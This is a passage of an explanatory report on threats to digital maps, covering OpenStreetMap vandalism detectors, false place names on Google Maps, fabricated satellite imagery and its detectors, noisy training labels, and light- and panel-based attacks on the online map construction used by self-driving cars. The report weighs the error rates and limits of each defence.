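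The local education authority reported the case to the police and the intelligence service, and told all school principals in the province to check their schools' names on digital maps regularly. This makes each school responsible for finding false labels on a map it does not control. Google did not answer Shafaq News's questions about how it checks such edits in conflict zones. A list of banned words would not have helped, because "Iranian Consulate" is a correct label for some buildings.

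### The reputation rules of OSMPatrol

OSMPatrol, which Pascal Neis and two colleagues published in 2012, was an early attempt to find OpenStreetMap vandalism automatically. It uses fixed rules to score each edit on the user's reputation, the type of object and how many of the object's tags are established ones, and it treats edits with high enough scores as suspicious. Someone has to set the rules and thresholds by hand, which Tempelmeier and Demidova call tedious and error-prone.

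In a test on changesets, half of which were vandalism, OSMPatrol caught 96% of the vandalism but also flagged about 82% of the legitimate changesets. Some of these false alarms probably arose because OSMPatrol assesses individual edits, whereas the researchers flagged a whole changeset if any edit in it looked suspicious. If each legitimate edit had an independent 10% chance of being wrongly flagged, this method would flag 65% of legitimate changesets containing ten edits, the median size in the test.

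Reputation rules are also hard to apply to beginners, who have no editing history. For *Detecting vandalism in OpenStreetMap*, Neis (2017) checked about 1,200 changesets by hand, mostly deletions by new contributors, invented data and edits related to *Pokémon Go*. He questioned the contributors of 283 of them and classed 45% of those changesets as related to vandalism. Some contributors replied that they had not known their changes would be saved to the live map, and such practice edits can look the same as vandalism in the database.

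### How OVID combines its evidence

Tempelmeier and Demidova's own detector, OVID, learns from past vandalism instead of following fixed rules. It is a neural network that assesses a whole changeset using three groups of features:

- **Changeset features** include the number of objects created, modified and deleted, the area covered, the editing software, the length of the user's comment and whether the user consulted aerial images.
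- **User features** include the account's age, the number of weeks in which the user was active, past edits and use of OSM's twelve most common types of tag.
- **Edit features** describe each edit separately. They include the type of object, its number of earlier versions and authors, the time since its last change, how many of its tags follow OSM's conventions and whether its name changed.

A changeset may contain one harmful edit among many harmless ones, and a plain average of the edit features would hide it. OVID therefore uses attention, a method by which a network learns how much weight to give each item:

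$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

Here $Q$ summarizes the changeset and its user, while $K$ and $V$ each contain one row of features per edit. Multiplying $Q$ by $K$ gives each edit a relevance score, and dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$, where $d_k$ is the number of features in a row, keeps the scores in a workable range. The softmax function turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, which the network uses to compute a weighted sum of the rows in $V$.

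If three edits have scaled scores of 0, 0 and 3, their weights are about 4.5%, 4.5% and 91%, whereas a plain average would give each edit a third of the weight. OVID runs several of these calculations in parallel, and each can learn to focus on a different combination of features. Further layers combine the result with the changeset and user features to produce a number between 0 and 1. OVID classes the changeset as vandalism if this number exceeds 0.5.

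OVID does not examine individual edits in changesets that exceed a maximum number of edits, for which the researchers tried values of 10, 20 and 30. For these changesets, it relies only on the other two groups of features. It would therefore not separately examine a false closure among hundreds of harmless edits.

### Training on reverted edits

OpenStreetMap keeps no list of vandalism, so Tempelmeier and Demidova built one from its 2014–2019 editing history. They looked for reverts whose comments contained the word "vandalism". If the comment identified the changeset at fault, they labelled that changeset as vandalism. Otherwise, they used the revert only if it deleted an object that a single user had edited, and they labelled that user's changesets to the object as vandalism.

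This gave the researchers about 9,000 examples of vandalism, and they added the same number of changesets chosen at random from the rest of the history. No user appeared in both the training and the test data, so OVID could not succeed by memorising individual vandals. The researchers also tested it on a second collection, about half of which was vandalism that OSM volunteers had identified by hand.

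For comparison, they tested a neural network by OSM contributors that treats a changeset as a sentence and ignores who submitted it. The false positive rates below follow from the published precision and recall figures:

| Detector | Reverted edits: vandalism caught | Reverted edits: false positives | Hand-identified set: vandalism caught | Hand-identified set: false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
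| OSMPatrol | 96% | 82% | 92% | 84% |
| Sentence-based network | 73% | 17% | 20% | 4% |
| OVID | 83% | 20% | 71% | 31% |

OVID's overall accuracy was 81% on the reverted edits and 70% on the second collection, the highest of the detectors tested on both. Without the user features, its accuracy on the second collection fell to 54%, barely better than guessing. Removing the edit features raised it slightly, to 72%. OVID therefore depends more on who made an edit than on what the edit changed, at least for small changesets like those in the second collection.

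As with the spoofing detectors, false alarms would matter more in daily use, where vandalism makes up far less than half of changesets. Suppose one changeset in a hundred is vandalism. Out of 10,000 changesets, OVID would catch 83 of the 100 bad ones and wrongly flag about 2,000 good ones. Volunteers would have to check about 25 alarms for each real case they found.

A stricter threshold reduces the number of false alarms. Tempelmeier and Demidova report a setting at which 97% of flagged changesets were vandalism, although it caught only 20% of all vandalism, and suggest that it could be used to block changesets automatically. If one changeset in a hundred were vandalism, however, the same setting would block about three good changesets for every bad one.

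### Vandalism that nobody caught

OVID's training examples are cases that volunteers had already found, and the selection rules narrow them further. If someone falsely closes an existing road, the edit enters the training set only if whoever repaired it wrote "vandalism" and identified the changeset. Some repairs leave no such record. Neis found that other volunteers had already reverted 24% of the changesets he questioned without mentioning it in the discussion.

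The researchers drew their examples of normal edits from the editing history, which still contains vandalism that nobody noticed. They argue that such cases are rare enough to ignore. This is reasonable for training, since a few wrong labels among 9,000 should do little damage, but it does not solve the problem that the test's examples of vandalism, like those used in training, are all ones that someone caught.

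Suppose vandals make 100 offensive name changes and 100 false road closures, and volunteers catch 90 of the name changes but only 10 of the closures. The labelled data then contains only the 100 edits they caught. A detector that recognised 83 of the 90 name changes and none of the closures would score 83%, the same as OVID. If it recognised the uncaught name changes at the same rate, it would detect about 46% of all 200 acts of vandalism. OVID may detect more closures than this, but its published score doesn't show whether it does.

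Measuring the gap would require checking a random sample of accepted edits against evidence from outside the map, such as recent street photographs or a visit. This would take a lot of work because most of the edits would be correct. A smaller sample limited to changes in access, direction and road connections would cover the edits most likely to affect routes.

A vandal could also corrupt the labels by reverting honest edits and writing "vandalism" in the comment. The researchers assume that their data contains no malicious reverts, which is plausible for a period when no detector was learning from them. The assumption would be less safe if OSM adopted OVID and retrained it regularly. During the 2023 attacks, some people already tried to turn the moderation system against honest mappers by sending the Data Working Group false complaints about users who were helping with repairs.

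### Google's Gemini check and the Warsaw edits

Google announced in April 2026 that it had begun using Gemini, its family of large language models, to screen suggested place names. In *New ways we're protecting businesses on Maps* (Samantaray, 2026), a Google product manager says the models can block edits that break the rules before they appear, including political commentary that depends on local knowledge. Google was rolling out the check worldwide. Android Authority's *Google Maps taps Gemini to crack down on political vandalism* (2026) points out that the check changed how Google enforces its rules, not the rules themselves.

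A language model should do better than a list of banned words, which cannot tell a slur from a valid label containing the same word. But nothing in the name "Iranian Consulate" shows that the building is a school. To catch that edit, the system would also have to compare the new name with the old one or with other records of the site.

Less than three months after the announcement, users renamed dozens of places in Warsaw. Notes from Poland (2026) reports almost 80 changes. The Presidential Palace became the "Hooligan Palace", a reference to the president's participation in organised football fights when he was young, and the Warsaw Rising Museum became the "Museum of the Rise of the Third Reich". Users renamed Piłsudski Square after Felix Dzerzhinsky, a Bolshevik of Polish origin who headed the Soviet secret police.

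Accounts differ on when places in Poland began to be renamed on Google Maps. Nova's *Координирана атака в Google Maps преименува знакови обекти във Варшава* (2026) gives the evening of Saturday 4 July, while Notes from Poland gives Sunday. Schoon's *Google Maps is restoring the names of locations in Poland* describes renamings over several weeks. Google had reversed most of the edits by Monday morning and blocked the accounts responsible.

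Two unnamed government sources told Polish media that they suspected Russia. Dariusz Standerski, the deputy digital affairs minister, rejected this and said it was probably children "messing around". He also said that errors sometimes occur when map services update their systems, and that this was one of them.

The Warsaw edits look like the kind the Gemini check was supposed to stop, but it is not known whether they went through it. If a software error let them bypass screening, they are not evidence of the model's judgement. The Polish site naTemat blames Google's Local Guides, volunteers who earn status by contributing, and says, without giving a source, that Google automatically approves mass edits from highly trusted accounts. If that is true, the weak point was Google's trust in those accounts. It is also possible that the model checked the names and approved them.

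However the false edit was made, several protections failed together. Nova reports that Google told the press it has additional safeguards for places of public importance, which should include a presidential palace.

Google's published totals do not measure how well its screening works. Samantaray says Google blocked 79 million inaccurate or unverified edits in 2025. Google's *New ways AI helps keep business information trustworthy* gives a 2024 figure of more than 70 million edits that broke its policies. A rise could come from better detection or from more bad edits, and neither figure includes the false edits that Google published.

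### Editing limits and their cost to newcomers

OSM cannot screen edits on this scale with paid staff. In the third quarter of 2023, 13 volunteers in its Data Working Group handled more than 1,100 new cases, and the five busiest did 93% of the work. Many cases involved vandals who removed or replaced Russian names. They used scripts to edit from many accounts, apparently created automatically, then deleted the accounts to make repairs harder. Some account names imitated those of real contributors.

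Another wave of vandalism followed in Israel. *What happens when VGI is threatened* (2025), a paper on volunteered geographic information (VGI) listed among the publications of the EU's Joint Research Centre, follows events from 20 October 2023, when Israeli contributors reported the vandalism, to the introduction of an editing limit. It treats the episode as a test of OpenStreetMap's assumption that participants mean well, and describes a conflict between making the map less vulnerable and keeping it open. In an earlier conference talk with the same title, Grinberger and Minghini (2024) called the damage large-scale. The OpenStreetMap Foundation credits the editing limit and restrictions on creating accounts with stopping the vandalism of Russian names.

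New OpenStreetMap (OSM) users can upload 1,000 edits an hour on their first day, and the limit rises to 100,000 an hour over the first week, according to HeiGIT's *Analyzing the Changesets of OSM Newcomers*. A contributor to the forum discussion *The new rate limiting prevents participants to Missing Maps mapathons from saving* mentioned an attack that deleted the names of more than 400,000 objects. One account would need about 400 hours to do this at the first-day limit, but only about four at the limit for week-old accounts. An attacker could also use 400 new accounts for an hour, which is why OSM had to restrict account creation as well.

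The limit offers no protection against a false bridge closure, which takes one edit.

OpenStreetMap's first-day edit limit also affects volunteers at mapathons, events where people, many of them beginners, trace buildings from satellite images. The humanitarian project Missing Maps uses the results in places that lack good maps. A rectangular building takes about five edits, one for each corner and one for the outline, so the limit allows about 200 buildings an hour. Some participants reached it and could not save their work. OpenStreetMap could exempt registered events, but vandals might then try to register events too.

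HeiGIT, a geoinformatics institute in Heidelberg, studied how the limit affected newcomers. After questions from OSM contributors, it repeated the analysis to include edits from accounts that had since been deleted. Vandals often delete their accounts, so leaving out these edits would make newcomers look more honest than they were and the limit look less useful.

Contributors to another forum discussion, *Cyber attacks in the OSM space*, debated stronger measures. Those in favour pointed out that one vandal can waste a lot of other people's time with little effort, and that only a small group of experienced mappers knows how to find and undo the damage. Some wanted to adopt methods from Wikipedia, where automatic filters block many bad edits and a scoring system picks out subtler ones.

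Opponents of prior approval replied that OSM's most important source of data is its crowd of mappers, and that preventing all abuse would mean closing the project to the public. They also noted that approval systems can fail, as Google's later did in Warsaw. One contributor argued that OSM should accept some damage to its database and focus on keeping that damage out of the apps people use.

A delayed copy of the map would give volunteers time to revert false edits before they reached apps, without restricting anyone's editing. According to a participant in the discussion, the OpenStreetMap Foundation had begun to seek money for a second database containing only data that had remained stable for a day, a week or a month. A one-week delay would have kept the false name of New York out of every app that used the copy, because volunteers reverted it quickly. But a false closure that nobody noticed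 would still enter the copy after a week. Real closures would also arrive a week late, so the apps would not warn drivers about a newly closed bridge during that time.

Another participant asked what "stable" meant. If it meant that nobody had changed an object for a week, a vandal could keep a road out of the copy by editing it every few days. Keeping each object's last stable version until a new one qualifies would avoid this, and is similar to what Zhu and colleagues proposed for disputed Wi-Fi access points.

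Trusted status would let experienced users avoid the delay, so real closures would reach drivers sooner. But it would give honest newcomers less influence and make old accounts more valuable to an attacker. Tempelmeier and Demidova argue that maintaining a fake account for a long time takes considerable effort. This should deter children playing a prank, but a landowner who wants a footpath removed from the map can take the time to do it.

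Movement data could be used to check a reported closure without relying on the editor's reputation. If phones continue to cross a bridge at normal speed after someone has marked it closed, the closure is probably false. An attacker would then have to stop those phones from reporting. This check works less well against a false road, because an attacker can simulate phones driving along it.

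## Fabricated satellite images

Mappers often settle disputes about a map by checking aerial or satellite images. If a landowner deletes a footpath from the map, a volunteer can find it in an image and restore it. This works only if the image is genuine, and generative models can now produce convincing satellite images of scenes that do not exist.

### From an overhead image to a road on the map

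A satellite or aircraft photographs the ground in strips. The supplier corrects the images for the camera's angle and the shape of the terrain, aligns them with known coordinates and cuts them into square tiles. Then either a person traces the roads and buildings, or a trained model marks the pixels that look like road and software joins them into lines.

A fabricated image could enter this process at three points. The first is a training archive, where the tracing model would learn false patterns from it, as it would from a real image with wrong labels. The model could then make errors in places the fake never showed. Researchers have published large collections of fakes for testing detectors. *GDD* (Arndt, Dias and colleagues, 2026) lists one with a million fakes and another with half a million. Anyone who copied these images without their labels could contaminate an archive by accident.

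An image supplier is the second point of entry. A fake image delivered this way would affect only the area it showed, but every customer who traced that area would copy the error. The third is an image shared after a disaster or military strike, when people updating a map may be too rushed to wait for their usual supplier.

### Tacoma with the look of Beijing

People faked satellite images by hand before they used neural networks to do it. In 2019, for example, a hand-edited image falsely showed a fire in New York's Central Park. *Deep fake geography?* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) examined fakes made by a neural network. The researchers, led by the geographer Bo Zhao, could not obtain existing AI-generated satellite images, so they made their own.

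They used a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator produces images and a discriminator tries to tell them from real ones, so that each improves against the other. Their version, CycleGAN, has two generators. One, $G$, turns a street-map tile $x$ into a satellite image, and the other, $F$, turns a satellite image $y$ back into a map tile. Besides rewarding realistic images, training penalises whatever the round trip loses:

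$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cyc}} = \mathbb{E}_x \lVert F(G(x)) - x \rVert_1 + \mathbb{E}_y \lVert G(F(y)) - y \rVert_1$$

The first term is the average difference between a map tile and the tile produced by converting it to an image and back. This difference is small only if the fake image shows the streets clearly enough for $F$ to redraw them. A network trained on Beijing gave Tacoma, Washington, taller buildings with long shadows, while one trained on Seattle gave it low buildings and greenery. According to the University of Washington, the roads and building locations in both versions stayed similar to the real ones.

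These fakes would do little harm to navigation, because roads traced from them would roughly match Tacoma's real streets. The method could do more harm, because the generator follows whatever street map it is given, even a false one.

### The 94% detection figure

The researchers built a dataset of 8,064 images, according to GeekWire. Half were real images of Tacoma, Seattle and Beijing, and half were fake images of Tacoma, split equally between the Seattle and Beijing styles. To tell real images from fakes, the researchers measured 26 features of three kinds: spatial features such as texture and sharpness, the distribution of colours, and frequency features, which describe how often patterns repeat across the image. GANs can leave faint, regular repetitions that the eye misses.

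Accounts of the study often say that this method detected 94% of the fakes. Freethink's *Can we stop “deepfake geography”?* gives that number without a source. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Geo-DefakeHop*, reran the method on the same dataset, training on 90% of the images and testing on the rest, and got lower figures:

| Features used | Fakes caught | Alarms that were correct |
|---|---|---|
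| Spatial | 74% | 78% |
| Colour | 86% | 73% |
| Frequency | 100% | 49% |
| All three | 92% | 83% |

About half the images were fake, so a detector that called every image fake would score the same as the frequency-based detector.

With all the features combined, the Tacoma method caught close to the widely quoted 94% of fakes, but its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 87%. The 2024 journal version of *Geo-DefakeHop* also gives 87% for the method. The 94% figure is therefore unconfirmed, and it does not account for false alarms. The combined result implies a false positive rate of nearly one in five.

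Chen and colleagues' own detector made no errors on the same test. It divides each tile into small blocks and concentrates on fine detail, which GANs reproduce less well than broad shapes. Resizing, compression and noise can blur this detail, but the detector still scored above 95% after each. However, the researchers trained it on images altered in the same way as the test images, whereas someone checking a picture from social media would not know what had been done to it.

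In slides titled *Deep Fake Geography?*, Bo Zhao (2022) says that the approach can detect fakes made by CycleGAN, which is a narrower claim than the popular one.

### Fakes from unfamiliar generators

In *Deepfake Geography*, Yerzhanuly (2025) compared two common types of image-recognition network on 138,064 images. A vision transformer, which relates distant parts of an image to each other, correctly classified 95.11% of the test images as real or fake. ResNet-50, a convolutional network that builds up its analysis from small neighbouring areas, correctly classified 87.02%. It sometimes labelled real deserts, cloudy oceans and noisy images as fake because they had so little structure.

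The paper's summary presents two image generators as the threat: StyleGAN2, a GAN, and Stable Diffusion, a diffusion model, which creates an image by gradually removing noise. But the fakes in the study came mainly from StyleGAN2 and CycleGAN, in two existing collections, one of them Bo Zhao's. The detector was trained and tested on images from these same collections, so the 95% figure does not show how it would perform on images from Stable Diffusion or any other generator it had not seen.

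Arndt and colleagues at Oak Ridge National Laboratory investigated that question with five other detectors. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of real images and the share of fake images classified correctly. Guessing scores 50%. Detectors trained on Bo Zhao's collection scored 98% to 100% on it, but averaged 50% to 70% on three other collections. Detectors trained on the StyleGAN2 collection scored 51% to 77% on fakes from models derived from Stable Diffusion. Yerzhanuly's transformer was not among the five, but its accuracy would probably also fall on unfamiliar collections.

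The Oak Ridge team assembled 18,410 images from six real sources and various recent generators to train more robust detectors. All five detectors generalised better after training on this collection than on one about fifty times its size, probably because the smaller collection was more varied. The best detector averaged 86% on the other collections.

The team then tested the detectors on fakes from new generators and real images from new sources:

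| Detector | Fakes caught, familiar generators | Fakes caught, new generators | Real images flagged, familiar sources | Real images flagged, new sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE | 99% | 79% | 1% | 18% |
| DINOv3-sup | 99% | 72% | 1% | 7% |
| SimLBR | 95% | 78% | 7% | 21% |
| Co-Spy | 100% | 83% | 10% | 46% |
| UnivFD | 75% | 72% | 45% | 32% |

The last column matters as much to a map maker as missed fakes do. SimLBR learns a tight boundary around the real images in its training data, so a real picture from an unfamiliar camera can fall outside it and be flagged as fake. Satellite operators regularly launch new sensors and change how they process images. The spoofing detector had a similar problem, raising many more false alarms when it moved to a tree-lined road.

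### Small changes to a real image

Removing one bridge from a genuine satellite image would be enough to mislead a map maker. Abady, Cannas and colleagues (2022) point out in *Overview on the Generation and Detection of Synthetic and Manipulated Satellite Images* that ordinary editing software can alter satellite images.

A detector that gives one verdict for a whole image could miss such a change, so researchers also train models to mark the altered pixels. Arndt and colleagues tested one, TruFor, on three kinds of alteration: copying part of an image elsewhere in it, pasting in part of a different image, and having a diffusion model redraw an area. After training on an older collection, TruFor scored an F1 of 0.95 on other images from that collection but 0.27 on Arndt and colleagues' images. The older collection contained only images in which a model had redrawn an area, so TruFor had not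 been trained on copied or pasted objects. Training it on their images raised the 0.27 to 0.80. TruFor had the most difficulty with objects copied within an image, whose colours and grain match their surroundings, and with images that the diffusion model had regenerated completely.

### Fakes in the 2026 war with Iran

Several fake satellite images appeared during the war with Iran that began in February 2026. *Tehran Times*, an English-language daily aligned with the Iranian state, posted before-and-after pictures that it said showed a destroyed US radar in Qatar. Chopra (2026), in *Fake AI satellite imagery spurs US-Iran war disinformation*, reports that the fake was an AI-altered Google Earth image from the previous year, showing a US base in Bahrain. A row of cars was in the same position in the original and the fake.

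Hindustan Times' *AI-modified satellite images spark new wave of misinformation online amid US-Iran war* reports that genuine images from the satellite company Planet Labs did show damage to the US system, so the event was not wholly invented. Proving that an image is fake therefore does not establish what happened at the place it supposedly shows.

Another image supposedly showed that US and Israeli jets had bombed the painted outline of an aircraft while Iran moved the real planes elsewhere. It contained nonsensical coordinates and SynthID, an invisible watermark that Google adds to images made with its AI tools. Brady Africk, a researcher who works with publicly available images, told Chopra that some recent fakes showed signs of AI generation, such as blurred details and odd angles, while others looked like manual edits.

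The *Tehran Times* picture drew millions of views, although views do not show that anyone believed it. There is better evidence that fake ground-level photographs have fooled professionals. The Decoder's *AI-generated war footage is going viral while real satellite imagery disappears* reports that Der Spiegel removed several pictures from its Iran coverage because they were very likely AI-generated. The pictures came from an agency called SalamPix and reached German picture databases through a French agency. Other German newspapers and broadcasters were also affected. The case shows how fakes can pass through established suppliers, although it involved press photographs rather than map images.

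Nothing in the reporting on these fakes suggests that any of them changed a navigation map in use. In 2021 Binghamton University, where one of Bo Zhao's co-authors worked, asked whether people could trust the maps on their phones and answered "So far, yes", but warned that this might not last. To send a driver down a false road, a fake would have to reach the people or models that trace the map, differ from the real scene in a way that affects roads, and pass any checks against older images and phone movements. The Tacoma fakes met none of these conditions, and the wartime ones aimed to influence public opinion.

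### A million images and a hundred fakes

As an illustration, suppose a map company receives a million images, 100 of them fake, and runs a detector on all of them. If the detector catches 94% of fakes and wrongly flags 5% of real images, it will flag 94 fakes and 49,995 real images. Only about one alarm in 530 would be correct, and checking them all at a minute each would take more than 800 hours.

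In general, if $\pi$ is the share of images that are fake, $s$ the share of fakes caught and $f$ the false positive rate, the share of alarms that are correct is

$$\frac{\pi s}{\pi s + (1-\pi) f}$$

The same detector becomes much more useful where fakes are common:

| Images checked | Share that are fake | Alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| Everything the company receives | 1 in 10,000 | 0.2% |
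| Only images that would change a road | 1 in 100 | 16% |
| Suspicious pictures shared after a strike | 1 in 2 | 95% |

The second row assumes that 10,000 of the million images would change the road map and that these include all 100 fakes. Comparing each new image with the existing map first would reduce alarms from about 50,000 to about 590. Fakes that changed nothing on the map would go undetected, but they would not harm it.

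Improving the detector alone would be harder. For half the alarms in the first row to be correct, the detector could wrongly flag only about one real image in 10,600. The Oak Ridge collection contains 8,500 real images, too few to confirm so low a rate even if a detector flagged none of them. The lowest false positive rate on new sources was 7%, achieved by DINOv3-sup.

A false alarm can also do harm outside map-making. *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War* (Alimardani and Rigot, 2026) argues that generative AI gives every side in a war a way to cast doubt on documented events. A detector that wrongly labelled a genuine image of a bombed school as fake would give an argument to people who deny the bombing. Bo Zhao told GeekWire that he preferred to tell users about "possible inconsistencies" and let them judge, unless the evidence was conclusive and the image socially important.

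### Signatures, suppliers and a second satellite

Forensic detectors look for traces of forgery in the pixels, but each new generator may leave different traces. Checking an image's provenance, the record of where it came from and what has happened to it since, does not depend on how a fake was made.

To sign an image digitally, the satellite operator computes a short code from the image file and its recorded place and time, then signs the code with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, and the check fails if even one pixel has changed. Legitimate processing also makes it fail. Map companies align, recolour, compress and cut up images, so each company in the chain would have to sign its own version and keep a link to the previous one. Older images have no signature, so a missing one would prove little for many years. In 2022, Bo Zhao proposed a related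 licensing system for satellite images based on non-fungible tokens, which are unique entries in a shared digital ledger.

SynthID instead marks artificial images. The mark is strong evidence of a fake, but its absence means little because other companies' generators and ordinary editing software do not add it.

A signature identifies the signer and shows that the file has not changed since it was signed, but it does not show that the signer photographed the place. If the agencies in the SalamPix case had signed everything they passed on, the fakes would have carried valid signatures. A map company that buys directly from a satellite operator has fewer intermediaries to trust, but it still relies on the operator's security.

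Images from a second satellite provide evidence that the first supplier does not control. The satellite company Vantor used its own images to show that pictures of a burning terminal at Niamey airport, in Niger, were fake. Chen and colleagues considered such checks possible for government analysts but far too slow for routine use, and extremely difficult for the public. The war made these checks even harder. The Decoder reports that Planet Labs extended its delay on detailed images of the region from four days to two weeks, and that Vantor blocked images of US and allied bases. Both companies denied acting on government orders.

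Road maps are easier to check this way than reports of a strike, because a map company can usually wait for another satellite to pass before it adds a road, while a journalist needs a second image within hours. The second image can also be much coarser. Free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites have 10-metre pixels, which are small enough to show whether a motorway exists but not a narrow lane. Few real changes to major roads would need a closer look, so the company could reserve its detailed images and human reviewers for smaller roads.

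## Unrepresentative training data in cars that draw their own maps

A model can learn to make mistakes even if nobody has tampered with its training data. The labels may be inaccurate, or the dataset may contain too few examples of some kinds of road. An attacker can later exploit the resulting weakness without access to the training data.

### Learning roads from imperfect maps

Models that trace roads and buildings from aerial images often learn from existing maps, because labelling images by hand is slow and expensive. *Learning to Label Aerial Images from Noisy Data* (Mnih and Hinton, 2012) describes two common errors in such labels. In omission noise, the map lacks an object that appears in the image, such as an alley. In registration noise, the map shows an object in the wrong place, such as a road drawn several metres to one side.

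Ordinary training compares the network's prediction for each pixel with the map. If the network is 99% sure that a pixel is road but the map lacks that road, training pushes the prediction towards 0. Mnih and Hinton instead treated the map as an unreliable record of the real scene. Where the map shows no road, their training target is the probability that a road is there anyway:

$$q = \frac{\theta_1\,\hat m}{\theta_1\,\hat m + (1-\theta_0)(1-\hat m)}$$

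- $\hat m$ is the network's own estimate of the probability that the pixel is road.
- $\theta_1$ is the probability that the map omits a real road pixel, which they set to 0.05.
- $\theta_0$ is the probability that the map shows road where there is none, which they set to 0.001.

Predictions of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.99 then give targets of about 0.05, 0.31 and 0.83. A missing label therefore has little effect on a prediction once the network has become confident from many other examples.

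To handle shifted labels, Mnih and Hinton's training procedure also tested moving each patch of the map in eight directions, and gave more weight to the positions that best matched the network's predictions.

They trained networks on a city where the mapped centre lines were often more than 5 metres from the real ones, and tested them on another city. The table shows how much of the road network each method found when 90% of the pixels it marked as road were correct:

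| Training method | Share of real road found |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | About 30% |
| Allowing for omissions | About 60% |
| Allowing for omissions and shifts | About 75% |

The method works best when omissions are scattered, but maps tend to leave out small roads and alleys in particular. If nearly all the alleys are missing, the network has few examples from which to learn that an alley is a road.

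### How much label error recent models tolerate

More data can compensate for some label errors. *Learning Aerial Image Segmentation from Online Maps* (2017) found that training on OpenStreetMap labels worked well but needed much more data than training on accurate hand-made labels.

In *Benchmarking Geospatial Foundation Models under Calibrated Label Errors*, Saif, Rahman and colleagues (2026) compared shifted labels, coarse labels, loosely drawn outlines and missing objects. They adjusted the severity of each type of error so that all types had the same overlap between faulty and correct labels, measured as shared area divided by combined area. On a set of French aerial images, training on labels with an overlap of 0.70 lowered the models' scores by an average of about 5 points out of 100.

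Random shifts did the least damage on all nine datasets in this comparison. An earlier study by Maiti and colleagues ranked shifts as the most damaging error, but it did not equalise the overlap, and its networks were not pretrained.

Shifted labels can still be a serious problem for road maps. Saif and colleagues limit their advice to targets that cover an area, such as burnt land. If the label for a field 100 metres wide is 5 metres off, its overlap with the true field (intersection over union) is 0.90, but for a road 8 metres wide the same error reduces the overlap to 0.23. A constant offset would probably do more harm than random shifts, which partly cancel out.

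Simulated errors may also make models look more tolerant than they are. In four of the five comparisons by Saif and colleagues, real label errors reduced accuracy more than simulated errors of similar severity did.

Missing objects remain hard to correct. *Align and Segment* (2026) describes a method that realigned OpenStreetMap building labels well but often produced blurry outlines, probably because it did not account for missing houses. *A Bayesian Approach to Segmentation with Noisy Labels via Spatially Correlated Distributions* (2025) reports that in tests with simulated errors, every method lost accuracy at the strongest setting, which combined a 30% omission probability with false buildings and distorted outlines.

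### How a car draws a map while driving

High-definition (HD) maps record lane lines and road edges to within centimetres, but they are expensive to make and soon go out of date. In online map construction, a car predicts this information as it drives:

1. Cameras facing in all directions capture the scene, sometimes together with lidar.
2. An encoder combines the images into a single view from above. This is difficult because a photograph does not directly record how far away each point is.
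3. A decoder predicts lane dividers, road edges and pedestrian crossings as lines or outlines, typically with 20 points each.

*Asymmetry Vulnerability and Physical Attacks on Online Map Construction for Autonomous Driving* (Lou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) lists Mobileye, XPeng and Li Auto among the companies that have adopted online map construction. Some companies also combine maps from many cars into a shared map, so an error in one car's map could reach others, although Lou and colleagues did not test this.

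Researchers usually score these models by average precision. A predicted line counts as correct if its average distance from the real one is below a limit, and the score averages the results for limits of 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5 metres. The scores below are out of 100.

### Forks that the model draws as straight roads

Lou and colleagues call a scene symmetric if the left and right road edges have similar or mirrored shapes, as on a straight road or at an ordinary crossroads. A scene is asymmetric if one edge turns away while the other stays fairly straight, as at a fork or merge. They tested two models on 100 scenes of each type from nuScenes, a public dataset recorded in Boston and Singapore:

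| Model | Asymmetric scenes drawn as symmetric | Symmetric scenes drawn as asymmetric |
|---|---|---|
| MapTR | 31 | 19 |
| VectorMapNet | 60 | 7 |

The bias towards symmetry is clear in VectorMapNet. It is weaker in MapTR, which also drew many symmetric roads as asymmetric. (The paper's text gives 35 instead of 31 for MapTR.)

An attacker can make these errors more likely by hiding the part of the scene where the road edges diverge. First, software searches a map for places where one road edge curves much more than the other, and a vision-language model, which analyses images and text together, removes false matches. The attacker then simulates a bright light or a printed panel at possible roadside positions and picks the position that changes the predicted map most. The attacker only needs to query the mapping model to choose a position for the light, but needs full access to the model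 to design the panel's pattern.

One form of the attack, road straightening, removes a turn from the predicted map, so the car cannot plan a route into it. Lou and colleagues suggest that someone could use this to remove the entrance to a business's car park from the map. The other form, an early-turn attack, makes the road seem to turn sooner than it does, so the planned path may cross the real edge of the road.

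### Digital and physical tests

For the digital tests, Lou and colleagues added simulated lights and panels to 100 asymmetric scenes from nuScenes and passed MapTR's maps to a standard path planner. They compared their method with a random search that could query the model equally often but did not use the symmetry bias:

| | No attack | Light, random search | Light, their method | Panel, random search | Panel, their method |
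|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road straightening: scenes with an unreachable destination | 27% | 34% | 44% | 33% | 44% |
| Early turn: scenes with a path across the real road edge | 10% | 22% | 27% | 11% | 21% |

The paper's headline figure of 44% unreachable routes includes 27% that were unreachable without any attack. For early turns with a light, random search accounted for most of the increase, and knowing about the bias added only 5 percentage points.

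Small losses in map accuracy had large effects on planned paths. The early-turn attack with a light lowered the road-edge score slightly, from 48.9 to 46.2, but nearly tripled the share of unsafe paths. Road straightening lowered the score further, to between 39 and 40.

A separate comparison gives stronger evidence that asymmetric roads are the weak point. When Lou and colleagues tried to make MapTR draw asymmetric scenes as symmetric, its score for road edges fell by 8 to 10 points. The score fell by only about 1 point when they tried to make it draw symmetric scenes as asymmetric.

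Adding lidar reduced the effect but did not eliminate it. When a light was used to cause road straightening, the share of unreachable destinations for another model, GeMap, rose from 19% to 36% with cameras alone and from 15% to 27% with cameras and lidar.

Lou and colleagues then tested eight asymmetric scenes on closed roads in an industrial park, using a car with six cameras. MapTR drew a straight road in all eight scenes with the light in place and in seven with the panel. Without interference, it did so in one scene. Early-turn attacks succeeded in three scenes with the light and two with the panel.

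These tests measured the predicted maps, not how a car would drive with them. The conditions also favoured the attacker, because the same car had recorded the scenes beforehand and returned to the same positions. The effect fades once a car passes the light or panel, and the panel failed in both night-time scenes. But the bias can also cause errors when nobody is attacking. In one test in traffic, a passing vehicle briefly hid the turn, which made MapTR draw a straight road.

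### Three causes of the bias

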